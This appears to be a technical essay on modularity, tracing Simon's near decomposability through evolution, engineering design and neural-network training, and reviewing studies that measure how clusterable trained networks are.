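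Their modularity score, Q, is the share of links that fall inside modules minus the share that random wiring would put there. A network of two equal halves, with no links between them and no finer grouping inside, would score 1 − ½ = 0.5. After 25,000 generations, Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The left and right pixels belonged to different modules in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it. The networks that evolved with the cost also adapted better to a new goal, although they had not been selected for that ability.

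A penalty on links removes those that contribute too little to performance, so it can divide a network into parts only where the task allows it. In this task, the links between the left and right halves are mostly unnecessary until the last step. The penalty could not divide a network that has to compute both the sum and the difference of its inputs, because each output needs both inputs.

### Hidden details and limited designers

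Engineers divide a system mainly because nobody can keep all of it in mind. A system of 30 decisions has 435 pairs that might interact. If five teams take six decisions each, each team has to consider only 15 pairs, 75 in all, plus any that cross between teams. This fits Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people decide with limited knowledge and limited ability to calculate.

The software engineer David Parnas gave this practice its best-known rule, information hiding, in 1972. Each module should hide one design decision that is likely to change, such as how the program stores its data. Other modules use it only through an interface, a fixed list of the requests it accepts and the results it returns. If the programmers later store the data differently, they rewrite only that module. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) quotes a similar definition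 from Baldwin and Clark, in which "the abstraction hides the complexity of the element" and the interface shows how the element interacts with the larger system.

An interface is a weak connection between parts that designers make on purpose. It can fail if they divide the system in the wrong places. Ethiraj and Levinthal describe the design of Intel's Itanium chip, which up to 500 people worked on in separate groups. When engineers sped up slow signals in one module, they often disrupted others, and hundreds of colleagues had to rework their designs.

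### How many parts to make

Frenken and Mendritzki (2012), in *Optimal modularity*, calculated how finely a designer should divide a system in which everything interacts with everything else. The system has N elements with A options each, and testing one complete design takes one period. Undivided, it takes A<sup>N</sup> periods to find the best design. The designer can instead create M equal modules and add M interface standards, which are extra elements that every module must respect. For each setting of the standards, the modules can be searched in parallel, so the whole search takes

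A<sup>M</sup> × A<sup>N/M</sup> = A<sup>M + N/M</sup>

periods. This is smallest when M is the square root of N.

With nine elements and two options for each, searching the undivided system takes 512 periods. Three modules of three elements require three standards, which can be set in eight ways. Each setting takes eight periods to search, for a total of 64. Nine modules of one element require 512 settings with two periods of search for each, or 1,024 periods in all, twice as long as searching the undivided system.

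Under this formula, a search with too few modules can take as long as one with too many. With 16 elements, both two modules of eight and eight modules of two take 1,024 periods, compared with 256 for four modules of four. This symmetry disappears when modules can contain smaller modules. For 100 elements with two options each, the search takes 2<sup>100</sup> periods with no division, 2<sup>20</sup> with two levels, about 2<sup>12.6</sup> with five and about 2<sup>15.8</sup> with ten. Frenken and Mendritzki conclude that it is safer to divide too much than too little. They assume that creating the interfaces takes no time, and they acknowledge that the best modular design is somewhat worse than the best undivided one, though the difference becomes negligible in large systems.

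Using simulations, Ethiraj and Levinthal reached the opposite conclusion. They modelled a system of 30 yes-or-no decisions in five groups, with strong links within the groups and a few between them. Each decision contributes a random number between 0 and 1, which depends on that decision and the ones that affect it, and the system's performance is the average of these contributions. The designers don't know the groups and split the decisions into some number of equal modules. In each period, they reverse one randomly chosen decision in every module and keep the change if that module's performance improves, regardless of the effect on the others.

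On average over 100 runs, the performance of designs with the correct five modules levelled off at 0.680. A single module with all 30 decisions improved more slowly, reaching 0.663 by period 100, but rose to 0.685 by period 1,000. With 30 modules of one decision each, performance hardly improved after period 10 and kept cycling between 0.565 and 0.575. Small errors in the number of modules mattered little, since designs with three or six modules did about as well as those with five.

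Two decisions are enough to show how such a cycle arises. In this invented example, each decision forms its own module and looks only at its own score:

| Decisions (a, b) | Score of a | Score of b | Total | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | b switches to 1 and scores 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | a switches to 1 and scores 0.4 |
| 1, 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | b switches to 0 and scores 0.6 |
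| 1, 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | a switches to 0 and scores 0.9 |

The last change leads back to the first row. Each change improves the result for the module that makes it, but the total never settles. A designer who judged both decisions together would stop at the first row, which has the highest total.

In another version, ten firms with the same problem could copy one another's modules when the copy performed better. When firms could improve only by copying, designs with too many modules did better than designs with too few, because copying a large module replaces many decisions and is more likely to bring in bad ones. When firms both copied and searched, the five-module design was again the best, at 0.718, and designs with 15 or 30 modules ended only slightly above their starting level. Search kept altering the small modules while copying spread them, so each process tended to undo the other's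 changes.

Frenken and Mendritzki attribute the disagreement to differences between the models. In theirs, the designer sets the interface standards first, and the modules are designed to fit them. In Ethiraj and Levinthal's, decisions in one module that affect its neighbours can change without coordination. Dividing a system finely therefore seems safe only when the interfaces stay fixed during work on the modules.

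### What each mechanism presupposes

The mechanisms need different conditions, and a process that meets one of them may not meet the others.

| Advantage of loose links | What it presupposes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness rises faster | Blind variation, and selection on total fitness | Random changes to a tangled system usually do damage elsewhere |
| Mutations have fewer side effects | Blind variation in genes that can each affect several traits | If every change affected one trait, there would be no side effects to limit |
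| Good parts from different designs can be combined | Recombination, and parts that still work after a move | A single line of descent has no other parts to take |
| Old parts serve new goals | Goals that change often and share subgoals | Under a fixed goal, a tangled solution can be just as fit |
| Wiring is cheaper | Links that cost something, and a task that allows a division | Without a cost, useless links can remain |
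| People can work on parts separately | Designers of limited capacity, and stable interfaces | A designer who could track every interaction would have less need to divide the system |

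## Whether those pressures act during gradient training

Ordinary gradient training meets hardly any of these conditions. Most of the evidence that it can produce weakly linked parts comes from experiments in which researchers added a pressure that is normally missing. The control runs, which lacked that pressure, are better evidence of what gradient descent does by default, and in most of them the parts stay mixed.

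### Which conditions ordinary training meets

A mutation changes genes at random, so it usually does harm somewhere in an organism whose parts depend heavily on one another. Gradient descent computes the changes to all the weights together, so it can make their side effects cancel. For example, a network might have two weights, a and b, and the outputs y₁ = a + b and y₂ = a − b. If y₁ is too low by 1 and y₂ is correct, changing only one weight can at best halve the squared error, because any change that improves y₁ makes y₂ wrong. Gradient descent with a suitable step size adds 0.5 to both weights, which raises y₁ by 1 and leaves y₂ unchanged.

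The cancelling is less reliable in a large network, because gradient descent computes the slope for each weight as if the others were fixed, then changes them all at once. Suppose 1,000 weights each have a curvature of 1, and every pair has a link of 0.1 in the Hessian. When all the weights move by the same amount, the links raise the curvature to 100.9, so training diverges unless the step size stays below about 0.02. In directions perpendicular to that one, the curvature is only 0.9, so the error shrinks by less than 2% per step. Without the links, a step size of 1 would remove the whole error in one step.

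Tangled networks can therefore learn more slowly, much as Simon expected tangled organisms to evolve more slowly. In evolution, faster lineages displace slower ones, but a training run has only one network. Pathways inside that network do compete, but in the cases that Saxe and colleagues analysed, the shared pathway learned fastest. Whole networks compete only when engineers try several designs and keep the one that trains best.

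The other conditions are mostly missing too. The loss function usually stays the same throughout training, and although successive batches differ, they are samples of one mixture. Networks do not swap weights during training, so no part has to work inside another network. The loss function measures only errors in the output, so a useless link does not raise the loss unless the engineer adds a penalty. People divide systems because they cannot track every interaction, whereas backpropagation computes the slope of the loss for every weight in one pass.

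| Pressure | In ordinary training | When researchers add it |
|---|---|---|
| Blind variation | Absent, since the gradient directs each change | Adding it would mean giving up the gradient |
| Changing goals with shared subgoals | Mostly absent | Clear effect in evolved networks, only indirect evidence from gradient training |
| Cost of links | Weight decay, which favours many weak links | Penalties that remove links give specialised parts, but too strong a penalty ruins performance |
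| Recombination | Absent | Parts taken from sparse networks can work in new arrangements, though training did not select them for it |
| Noise that grows with activity | Present if the engineer uses dropout | Independent functions separate, and error rises with the noise |
| Competition between groups of units | Absent | Groups specialise, usually for about a point of accuracy or less |

### Changing goals

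*The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) reviews evolutionary models in which modularity decreases once the goals stop varying and generally does not arise when goals change at random. If the same holds for gradient training, a network with one fixed loss should not become modular.

It is less clear that switching goals would help gradient descent the way it helps evolution. If training continues after each switch until the new goal is met, the weights move roughly to a nearby solution each time, and over many switches they should drift to where solutions for the different goals lie close together. This favours keeping whatever the goals share but, at least in a linear network, it does not favour a separate unit for each shared subgoal.

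Suppose the goal alternates between y = x₁ + x₂ and y = x₁ − x₂. In a tidy network, one hidden unit carries x₁ and the other x₂, and the output weights change from (1, 1) to (1, −1). In a mixed network, the hidden units carry (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, and the output weights change from (√2, 0) to (0, √2). Each unit in the mixed network computes one goal's answer, up to a constant factor, instead of one of the inputs the goals share. The output weights move a distance of 2 in both networks. Adding more goals would not make the distances differ, because rotating the hidden layer preserves the distance between any two settings of the output weights.

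Researchers more often train a network on many tasks at once. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, cites studies in which such training made image networks and recurrent networks more modular. He suggests that the experiments on changing goals may explain this effect. That explanation is doubtful, because the sum of several losses is still a single unchanging goal, and a network that must do all its tasks at every step gains nothing from being easy to readapt.

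### Penalties on links

Weight decay is the only penalty on links that ordinary training commonly includes. In plain gradient descent, it is equivalent to adding the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which is called an L2 penalty. An L1 penalty adds the sum of their absolute values instead. The choice between the two matters when a network can deliver a signal either through one link of strength 1 or through two links of strength 0.5 from units that carry the same signal.

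| Penalty on each link | One link of 1 | Two links of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Its square (L2) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Its absolute value (L1) | 1 | 1 |
| The square root of its absolute value | 1 | 1.41 |

An L2 penalty is lower when the same total weight is spread over many links, a square-root penalty is lower when it is concentrated in a few, and an L1 penalty is the same either way. L1 also pushes an unneeded link towards zero with constant force, while the push from L2 weakens as the link shrinks.

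Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, compared all three. Their network had three hidden layers of 300 units and received two lists of seven binary digits, *a* and *b*. It computed a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at once, with a separate block of outputs for each rule. After training it, they set each weight to zero in turn and recorded how much each rule's output changed. For each rule, they kept only the most important weights, at most about a quarter of each layer's, and set the others to zero.

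With the L1 penalty, these small subnetworks computed their own rule nearly as well as the full network did, and the other rules less well. Without a penalty, the subnetworks were larger and did not fully compute their own rule. The L2 penalty also produced larger and less accurate subnetworks than the other two penalties did.

Shi and colleagues also scored how specific each important weight was to a single rule. Without a penalty, the median scores after 5,000 passes through the data were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 in the three layers of weights. With a fairly strong L1 penalty, the median score in the third layer rose from 0.52 after 1,000 passes to 0.88 after 5,000. The first layer stayed much less specialised, which makes sense if all five rules need similar information about the digits.

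They then connected the parts in a new way. The addition part computed a + b, and the multiplication part took that output and *a* to give a(a + b). Under the stronger penalties, the result was at least as accurate as the full network's own answer. This also worked without a penalty, but the parts were much larger. The parts resemble the subassemblies in Hora's watches. However, the researchers rounded the signals between the two parts to binary digits and fed them in again as fresh inputs, so the clean interface came from the researchers rather than from training.

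The accuracy figures for the parts are relative to the full network trained under the same penalty, so they don't measure how much the penalty reduced the full network's performance. A strong penalty did reduce performance in the reinforcement learning experiments of *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), in which networks learned from rewards. As the penalty on links rose, separate groups emerged for horizontal and vertical movement. Beyond the point where the groups were fully isolated, the networks came to use only information about the goal, and at a certain penalty strength the reward collapsed.

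Other researchers have penalized long links more than short ones. The units of an artificial network have no natural positions, so the experimenter must assign them before applying such a penalty. Salatiello cites studies in which a bias towards short links led networks to divide tasks into subtasks and to forget less when they learned new tasks. These results agree with the evolutionary experiments on wiring cost, but they also depend on the same explicit pressure.

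### Noise that grows with activity

Real neurons fire irregularly, and the variance of their firing tends to rise with the average rate, as in a Poisson distribution. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, added this kind of noise to artificial networks while training them by gradient descent.

The network had four inputs, three hidden layers of 32 units and four outputs. Its task was about as decomposable as possible, since it had to learn four unrelated curves, with each output depending on one input. The noise in a unit with activity *h* had a variance of σ²|h|<sup>α</sup>, with σ = 0.1. With α = 0 the noise is the same at every level of activity, with α = 1 it resembles the noise of real neurons, and with α = 2 its standard deviation is proportional to activity.

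Qian and colleagues grouped the units of each layer by the similarity of their incoming weights. With α = 1 or 2, they found four groups, one for each curve. Without noise, or with α = 0, the networks learned mixed solutions, in which later layers undid the mixing done by earlier ones. So gradient descent did not separate the four tasks by default, even though nothing required links between them.

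The mathematics of one layer explains part of the difference. A unit's noise reaches the outputs through its outgoing weights, so it adds

σ² Σ W²|h|<sup>α</sup>

to the expected squared error, where the sum runs over units and their outgoing weights W. For α = 0 this is just an L2 penalty. Rotating the hidden layer leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so mixing costs nothing. In a network with activation functions a rotation also alters what the network computes, so this argument cannot be the whole story there. But Qian and colleagues also trained such a network with an explicit L2 penalty and again found no modules.

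When the noise grows with activity, a small example shows why mixing can cost more. Two signals s₁ and s₂ are each +1 or −1 at random. Two hidden units have to carry them, and their activities cannot be negative, so each unit needs a constant added to its signal. The tidy code is h₁ = s₁ + 1 and h₂ = s₂ + 1. The mixed code is

h₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 + √2 and h₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 + √2.

Both codes reproduce both signals exactly, with outgoing weights of the same size. The average of h₁² + h₂² is 4 for the tidy code and 6 for the mixed one, so with α = 2 the mixed code has 50% more noise. If the activities could be negative, neither code would need the constants, and the average would be 2 for both. This is consistent with another control run, in which a linear network without added constants stayed mixed even with α = 2.

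The tidy code's advantage also depends on which combinations of signals occur. Suppose that only one signal is active at a time, so that (s₁, s₂) is (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), each equally often. The signals are still uncorrelated, but the tidy code has a total mean squared activity of 3, while the mixed code needs a constant of only 1/√2 and has a total of 2. A limit on activity would therefore favour mixing. In this example, the tidy code has the advantage when every extreme value of one signal occurs together with every extreme value of the other, and a lack of correlation alone is not enough.

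Qian and colleagues turned the formula into a penalty that needs no noise, the sum of W²h² over all layers, and it also produced four groups. A plain penalty on activity did too, but left some units permanently inactive. They report that an L1 penalty gave sparse networks without modules. This seems to contradict Shi and colleagues, but Shi and colleagues looked at which rules each weight affects, while Qian and colleagues clustered units by their inputs, a method that becomes unstable when many units have no inputs.

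They also mixed two of the four signals, either before or after the curves. The networks with the new penalty confined the mixing to the first layer when it came before the curves and to the last layer when it came after, and kept the groups separate in the other layers. This is close to what Simon meant by near decomposability, since the groups interact only where the task requires it.

In small networks, stronger noise made the groups clearer but also raised the error on new data. The networks also needed a great deal of data before the groups appeared. Learning that an output does not depend on an input requires examples that lie close together and differ in that input. If each of D inputs has to be cut into *m* intervals, the number of examples grows roughly as D·m<sup>D</sup>. With ten intervals, four inputs require about 40,000 examples and eight require 800 million, up to a constant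 factor. A learner built to treat the four curves as separate would need only about ten.

### Competition between groups of units

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a layer of 512 units into four groups that competed for each image. The training procedure set all but the most active group to zero. An extra loss term, which did not use the image labels, favoured a clear winner for each image and equal use of the four groups across many images.

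The network with competition correctly classified 57.8% of photographs from 100 classes, and an ordinary network 58.8%. Rossigneux and Haroun measured how much the class of an image reveals about which group is most active, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to about 1.39 (the class determines the group). The score was 0.65 with competition and 0.04 without. Similar classes went to the same group about three times as often as chance would predict. A penalty on links between groups, like the one Golechha and colleagues used, gave a score of only 0.05, so weakly linked groups need not have different functions.

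Their damage test gave less favourable results. They switched off one group at a time and compared the loss of accuracy on the classes that used that group most with the loss on all other classes. In the layer where they ran the main comparison, the difference was 11.0 percentage points with competition and 10.6 in the ordinary network, so by this test competition had hardly made the groups more specialised. The effect was much stronger in the next layer, where the difference was 18.2 points with competition and 6.8 in the ordinary network.

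Another control run kept the competition term in the loss but let all four groups pass on their signals. Each group still came to respond to particular classes, but the groups depended on one another, and accuracy fell when only the winner was left active. In Simon's terms, these groups had separate functions but strong links. In the single-winner version, a rule removes the links inside that layer. Rossigneux and Haroun also fixed the number of groups and where each was centred in the layer, so gradient descent determined only each group's width and function.

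### Pressures that may already be there

Dropout, a widely used technique, sets randomly chosen activities to zero during training. With probability *p* a unit's activity *h* becomes 0, so the average squared disturbance is ph². This is noise with α = 2. Qian and colleagues trained their network with dropout at p = 0.05 and found that it also promoted modular connections. Using dropout to prevent overfitting may therefore also push a network towards separate parts.

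Dropout also encourages redundancy. If one unit with activity 1 delivers a signal through a link of 1, dropout adds an error of *p*. If ten units each carry the signal and deliver it through links of 0.1, the error is only *p*/10. So dropout favours dense links among units that carry the same signal, and in the example with independent signals it also discourages mixing them. Both effects fit Simon's definition, provided the network has units to spare. A network that must store more features than it has dimensions cannot give each feature ten units. The evidence for modules comes from four independent curves in a small network, so we can't assume that dropout would separate the overlapping skills of a language model.

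Modular networks also learn new combinations of familiar parts from less data. Qian and colleagues showed this with networks that were modular from the start, and proposed that evolution may have given brains a similar initial modularity. But this advantage can't make a mixed network more modular within one training run, because the gradient depends on the loss on the current examples, not on how many examples the network would have needed with a different structure.

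A more general argument concerns how much of parameter space, the space of all possible weight settings, each function takes up. The forum post *Neural Network have a bias towards Highly Decomposable Functions* treats a network with *l* layers as a chain of *l* simpler functions. The number of weight settings that produce a function f is then

N(f) = Σ N(f₁) × N(f₂) × … × N(f<sub>l</sub>),

where the sum runs over all the ways of writing f as such a chain. If we choose weights at random, functions that split into simple pieces in many ways come up more often.

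Suppose each layer does one of four things to a single binary digit, with equal probability: copy it, flip it, always output 0 or always output 1. Two layers have 16 combinations, of which six always output 0, six always output 1, two copy the digit and two flip it. With ten layers, 99.9% of the combinations output a constant. The functions with the most decompositions here ignore their input, so they are simple but hardly systems of interacting parts.

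The pieces in this argument are stages in a sequence, and each stage may depend on everything in the one before. Simon's groups sit side by side and interact weakly, so a network could consist of simple stages without having any such groups.

The argument compares different functions, whereas near decomposability concerns how a network implements the function it has learned. Counting the ways to implement one function favors non-modular networks. Qian and colleagues describe modular solutions as a vanishingly small fraction of all solutions to a task. In a linear network, for example, few rotations of the hidden layer align the signals with single units. With two hidden units, a random direction has a one in nine chance of lying within five degrees of a unit's axis. With ten units, the chance is below one in a billion.

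Near a minimum, weakly linked weights have a smaller set of good solutions than strongly linked weights with the same individual curvatures, even though fewer of them have to be right together. For two unlinked weights with curvature 1, the settings with a loss below some small limit form a circle. A link of 0.9 stretches the circle into an ellipse with 2.3 times the area, because an error in one weight can now compensate for an error in the other.

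Even a correct count of volume would only show where random sampling ends up. Gradient descent starts at one point and follows the slope, and small initial weights bias it in ways that a uniform count leaves out.

### How groups of neurons form in a language model

Language models train on a far richer mixture of tasks than the networks in these experiments, usually without an added pressure towards modules. In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) followed the first steps of such training in a model with 410 million weights. At every step they measured how much each neuron (a unit in the feed-forward layers) mattered to each of 14 small tasks. Each task used pairs of prompts that differ at one point, which changes the right continuation. A neuron's score was the difference in its activity between the two prompts, multiplied by the slope of the model's preference for one continuation over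 the other. For each task they listed the 983 highest-scoring neurons, 1% of the total.

Before any training, the lists for two closely related grammar tasks shared 15.3% of their neurons, while two random lists would share about 1%. Both tasks tested whether nouns agree with words like "this" and "these", one with regular nouns and the other with irregular nouns. A third version, with an adjective before the noun, shared only about 3% of its list with either. Li and Li use a baseline of 4.2%, the average overlap with this third version after one step, so 15.3% is about 3.6 times the baseline.

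A network with random weights has not yet learned any skills, so the overlap at this point cannot come from learning. Li and Li attribute it to an alignment between the structure of the inputs, the random weights and the output layer, but say they cannot explain the mechanism. A plausible explanation is that similar prompts excite similar neurons. Overlap before training weakens the idea that groups first arise because training separates tasks that interfere with one another.

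Training then increased the overlap of the two related tasks, mainly in jumps of 6.7 percentage points at step 19 and 15.4 at step 80, reaching between 53% and 61%. A second run had jumps at similar times. Li and Li describe this as the grouping locking in, but the evidence for a special event at step 80 is not strong. Their first run also contains a fall of 15.1 points followed by a rise of 14.9 between steps 114 and 116, which they leave unexplained. The set of shared neurons also kept changing. Of the 2,303 neurons that the two tasks ever shared up to step 85, 165 were shared at both step 24 and step 80, and 1,124 entered or left the shared set at least three times in all.

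The overlap grew only for tasks the model was learning. The model's error on the physical-reasoning tasks barely fell, and except during a brief rise, the lists for those tasks overlapped with one another about as much as with the lists for other subjects.

Li and Li's measurements also ruled out eight explanations. The neurons that served the two related tasks were not replaced wholesale, and the group did not move to other layers. The change was reversible, since in one run the overlap fell back to 19% and then recovered to 30% without intervention. The third task's neurons were never completely cut off from gradients, and a proposed balance between gradients and weight sizes did not hold. Three proposed mechanisms for the grouping also failed, including the idea that the first layer responds to a word like "this" together with the noun right after it.

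During training, the neurons shared by the two related tasks received 2.25 times as much gradient as those of the third task, and later 2.73 times. But the updates to the two groups were about equal in size, and so were their weights. We'd expect this from the optimiser, a variant of Adam, because it rescales its steps so that they depend little on the size of the gradient. Larger gradients therefore don't necessarily make weights grow more.

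The study covers two runs of one small model, over at most 165 steps. The runs differed in numerical precision and perhaps in other ways. More importantly for Simon's question, a list of important neurons doesn't show how strongly those neurons interact with the rest of the network. Two tasks could have no important neurons in common and still depend on each other through every layer.

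## How strongly the weights of trained networks cluster

The usual way to measure how strongly groups of units are linked, using only a network's weights, is to treat the network as a graph, divide it into clusters with an algorithm, and measure how much connection strength crosses between them. Filan, Casper and colleagues applied this method to image classifiers in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). Most of the trained networks clustered somewhat better than untrained ones, but their clusters were far less separate than the rooms in Simon's example of a building.

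### From a network to a graph

Each unit, including the input pixels and the outputs, becomes a node. The strength of the link between two units in neighbouring layers, A<sub>ij</sub>, is the absolute value of the weight between them. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each node is a channel, the set of units that share a filter.

A unit's degree is the total strength of its links, and the volume of a cluster, vol(X), is the sum of its units' degrees. W(X, X̄) is the total strength of the links from the cluster X to everything outside it. The score for a division into *k* clusters is the normalised cut:

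n-cut = W(X₁, X̄₁)/vol(X₁) + … + W(X<sub>k</sub>, X̄<sub>k</sub>)/vol(X<sub>k</sub>).

A random walker on the network moves from unit to unit, choosing each link with probability proportional to its strength. In the long run it visits each unit in proportion to the unit's degree, so the chance that a walker in cluster X leaves at the next step is W(X, X̄)/vol(X). N-cut divided by *k* is the average of this chance over the clusters. N-cut is therefore a direct estimate of the coupling in Simon's sense, though it averages over the units of a cluster, whereas Courtois's measure uses the worst unit.

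We can apply the formula to Simon's building, with the heat coefficients as links. Room A has two links of 100 inside it, which count from both ends, and links to other rooms that add up to 6. Its volume is 406. Room C is the same, and room B has one link of 100 inside and links of 12 outside. So

n-cut = 6/406 + 12/212 + 6/406 = 0.086,

and the average chance of leaving a room is 2.9%.

Suppose a network has no structure, so that all its weights are equally strong and each of *k* equal clusters contains the same share of every layer. The walker then leaves its cluster with probability (k − 1)/k at each step. Summed over the *k* clusters, this gives an n-cut of k − 1, which is 3 for four clusters and 11 for twelve.

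Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is infeasible for large graphs, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which approximates it. The algorithm computes the *k* patterns that fade most slowly in the random walk, like the lasting temperature differences between rooms. In a graph with weakly linked groups, these patterns are nearly constant within each group. The algorithm uses each unit's values in the *k* patterns as its coordinates and groups units that lie close together.

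Some of the clusters may be runs of neighbouring layers, which would make them successive stages of the network rather than groups that sit side by side. If a network has five equally strong sets of weights, cutting the middle one gives an n-cut of 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4, however the weights are arranged inside each set. This probably explains why Filan and colleagues got scores of only 0.31 to 0.33 with two clusters, and why no trained network beat its controls in that case. Values also differ between papers because *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a follow-up that studies what the clusters do, defines n-cut with a factor of one half.

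### Trained networks against shuffled ones

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an early version of the study, trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, ten on each of three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). Training ended with pruning, which gradually set 90% of the weights to zero.

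A low n-cut alone is weak evidence of clustering, because a graph with a few strong links and many weak ones is easier to divide even if the links are in random places. The study therefore compared each trained network with 320 copies whose weights were randomly shuffled within each layer. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. The study used four clusters, and the last column gives n-cut divided by four.

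| Images | Dropout | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Networks that beat every shuffle | Chance of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 | 50% |
| MNIST | yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 | 46% |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 | 47% |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 | 52% |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 | 46% |

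Without dropout, the result depended on the image dataset. Every Fashion-MNIST network was easier to divide into clusters than all of its shuffled versions. The same was true of about two-thirds of the MNIST networks, but only one of the ten CIFAR-10 networks. Five of the other CIFAR-10 networks were harder to divide than all of their shuffled versions.

A difference reliable enough to beat all 320 shuffles can still be small. For Fashion-MNIST without dropout, the walker leaves a cluster 47% of the time in the trained network and 50% of the time in the shuffled ones. Randomly initialised networks scored 2.3 to 2.45, which means the walker leaves about 60% of the time. The 2020 paper calls the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense", and the comparison with Simon's building, where the walker leaves 2.9% of the time, supports that description.

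The effect of dropout surprised the researchers, who had thought dropout might make units spread their connections widely. The effect fits a later finding by Qian and colleagues that noise which grows with activity separates independent functions.

### Pruning, learning and the task

The 2021 study repeated the measurements with twelve clusters and 50 shuffles, and scored the networks both before and after pruning. Untrained networks had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4. Ordinary training on MNIST, without dropout or penalties, lowered this to 10.02, and pruning then lowered it to 8.88. The walker's chance of leaving its cluster was about 86% before training, 84% after training and 74% after pruning. So most of the change came from pruning, a step engineers add, rather than from gradient descent on the full network.

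Even that overstates how much pruning changed the arrangement of the weights. The value for shuffled copies also fell with pruning, from 10.17 to 9.18, because a sparse graph is easier to cut. The gap between trained and shuffled networks roughly doubled, from 0.14 to 0.30. Another control shuffled only the weights that remained after pruning, so the same pairs of units stayed linked. These copies clustered better than fully shuffled ones but worse than the trained networks, so both the choice of surviving links and their strengths contributed to the clustering.

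Gradient steps alone do not cause clustering. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, which the networks could not learn. Their n-cut before pruning was 10.29, the same as for untrained networks, and after pruning it matched that of the shuffled copies. When they reduced the set to 3,000 noise images, the networks without dropout memorised all the labels, and all ten had a lower n-cut than every shuffled copy, at 8.75 against 9.15. Clustering appeared only when the networks learned something, even if the labels they learned were arbitrary.

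They also built a task that divides naturally. Each image held two digits side by side, and the answer was the last digit of their sum, so one part of the network could have processed the left digit and another the right. After pruning, these networks scored 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffles. When the two digits were always the same class and that class was the answer, the figures were 8.92 and 9.04. With clothing in place of digits, the gap between the networks and their shuffles was only slightly larger for the sum than for the shared class. Even in the best case the walker left its cluster about 70% of the time, so the divisible task did not come close to producing separate halves.

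Weight penalties had inconsistent effects. Fully connected MNIST networks trained with an L1 penalty scored 9.06 before pruning, while their shuffled copies scored 6.50. The surviving weights were few enough to form well-separated clusters, but training left them less clustered than random shuffling did.

Convolutional networks gave even weaker results. Small ones trained on MNIST without a penalty scored 10.69, against 10.67 for their shuffles, and after pruning they were harder to divide than the shuffles. Filan and colleagues also examined six large classifiers that others had trained on ImageNet photographs. All six were significantly more clusterable than their shuffles, but the difference for ResNet-50 was only 1.4% (4.13 against 4.19). Inception-V3 had the lowest score, 2.91, but its shuffles scored 2.94, so nearly all of its clustering came from the parallel branches its designers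 had built in.

### What absolute weights leave out

A weight graph omits the signs of the weights, so it includes links whose effects cancel, and a network can have a high n-cut even when its computation is decomposable. In the mixed form of the linear network with two hidden units from the section on modes, x₁ reaches y₂ along two paths with strengths 1.2 × 0.8 and −1.6 × 0.6, which add up to zero. The network computes 4x₁ and x₂ separately, yet every division of its graph into two clusters has an n-cut of at least 0.86. The tidy form computes the same function and has an n-cut of 0.

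A low n-cut can also result from how the weights are scaled. If a hidden unit replaces negative numbers with zero, we can multiply its incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing what the network computes. In a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, with all eight weights equal to 1, no division into two clusters has an n-cut below 1. Suppose we rescale the first hidden unit this way and do the reverse for the second. We can then put the inputs and the first hidden unit in one cluster, and the second hidden unit and the outputs in the other. This division has an n-cut of 0.02, although the network still computes the same function.

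When Filan and colleagues trained networks to have a low n-cut, they rescaled every hidden unit after each training step to keep the overall size of its incoming weights fixed. This prevents the network from lowering its n-cut by rescaling alone.

The graph also doesn't reflect how active the units are on the data. A weight of 0.01 from a unit whose activity is usually 100 carries as much signal as a weight of 1 from a unit whose activity is 1. A strong link to a unit that is never active carries nothing. Filan and colleagues left activity out so that their measure would not depend on a particular set of inputs. N-cut therefore describes how the network is wired, which may differ a good deal from how strongly its parts interact when it runs.

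### Training networks to cluster

Gradient descent might produce weakly linked clusters when the loss rewards them, even if it seldom does so by default. Filan and colleagues added to the loss the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues of the matrix that spectral clustering uses. When the first *k* of these eigenvalues are all close to zero, the graph nearly separates into *k* pieces. They tested this on a small network and on digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels.

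They also tried changing only the starting weights. They gave each hidden unit one of ten tags at random, multiplied the weights between units with different tags by 0.6 and those between units with the same tag by 4.6, and then trained as usual. This scaling keeps the average size of the weights the same. Before training, a walker moving between hidden layers has a 54% chance of changing tags instead of 90%.

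| Method and network | n-cut, ordinary | n-cut, with method | n-cut, its shuffles | Test accuracy, ordinary | Test accuracy, with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, small digits | 10.02 | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| Penalty, small digits, pruned | 7.11 | 5.51 | 6.31 | 93.4% | 89.6% |
| Clustered start, MNIST, pruned | 8.88 | 5.75 | 9.20 | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| Clustered start, Fashion-MNIST, pruned | 8.69 | 6.27 | 9.07 | 89.4% | 89.3% |

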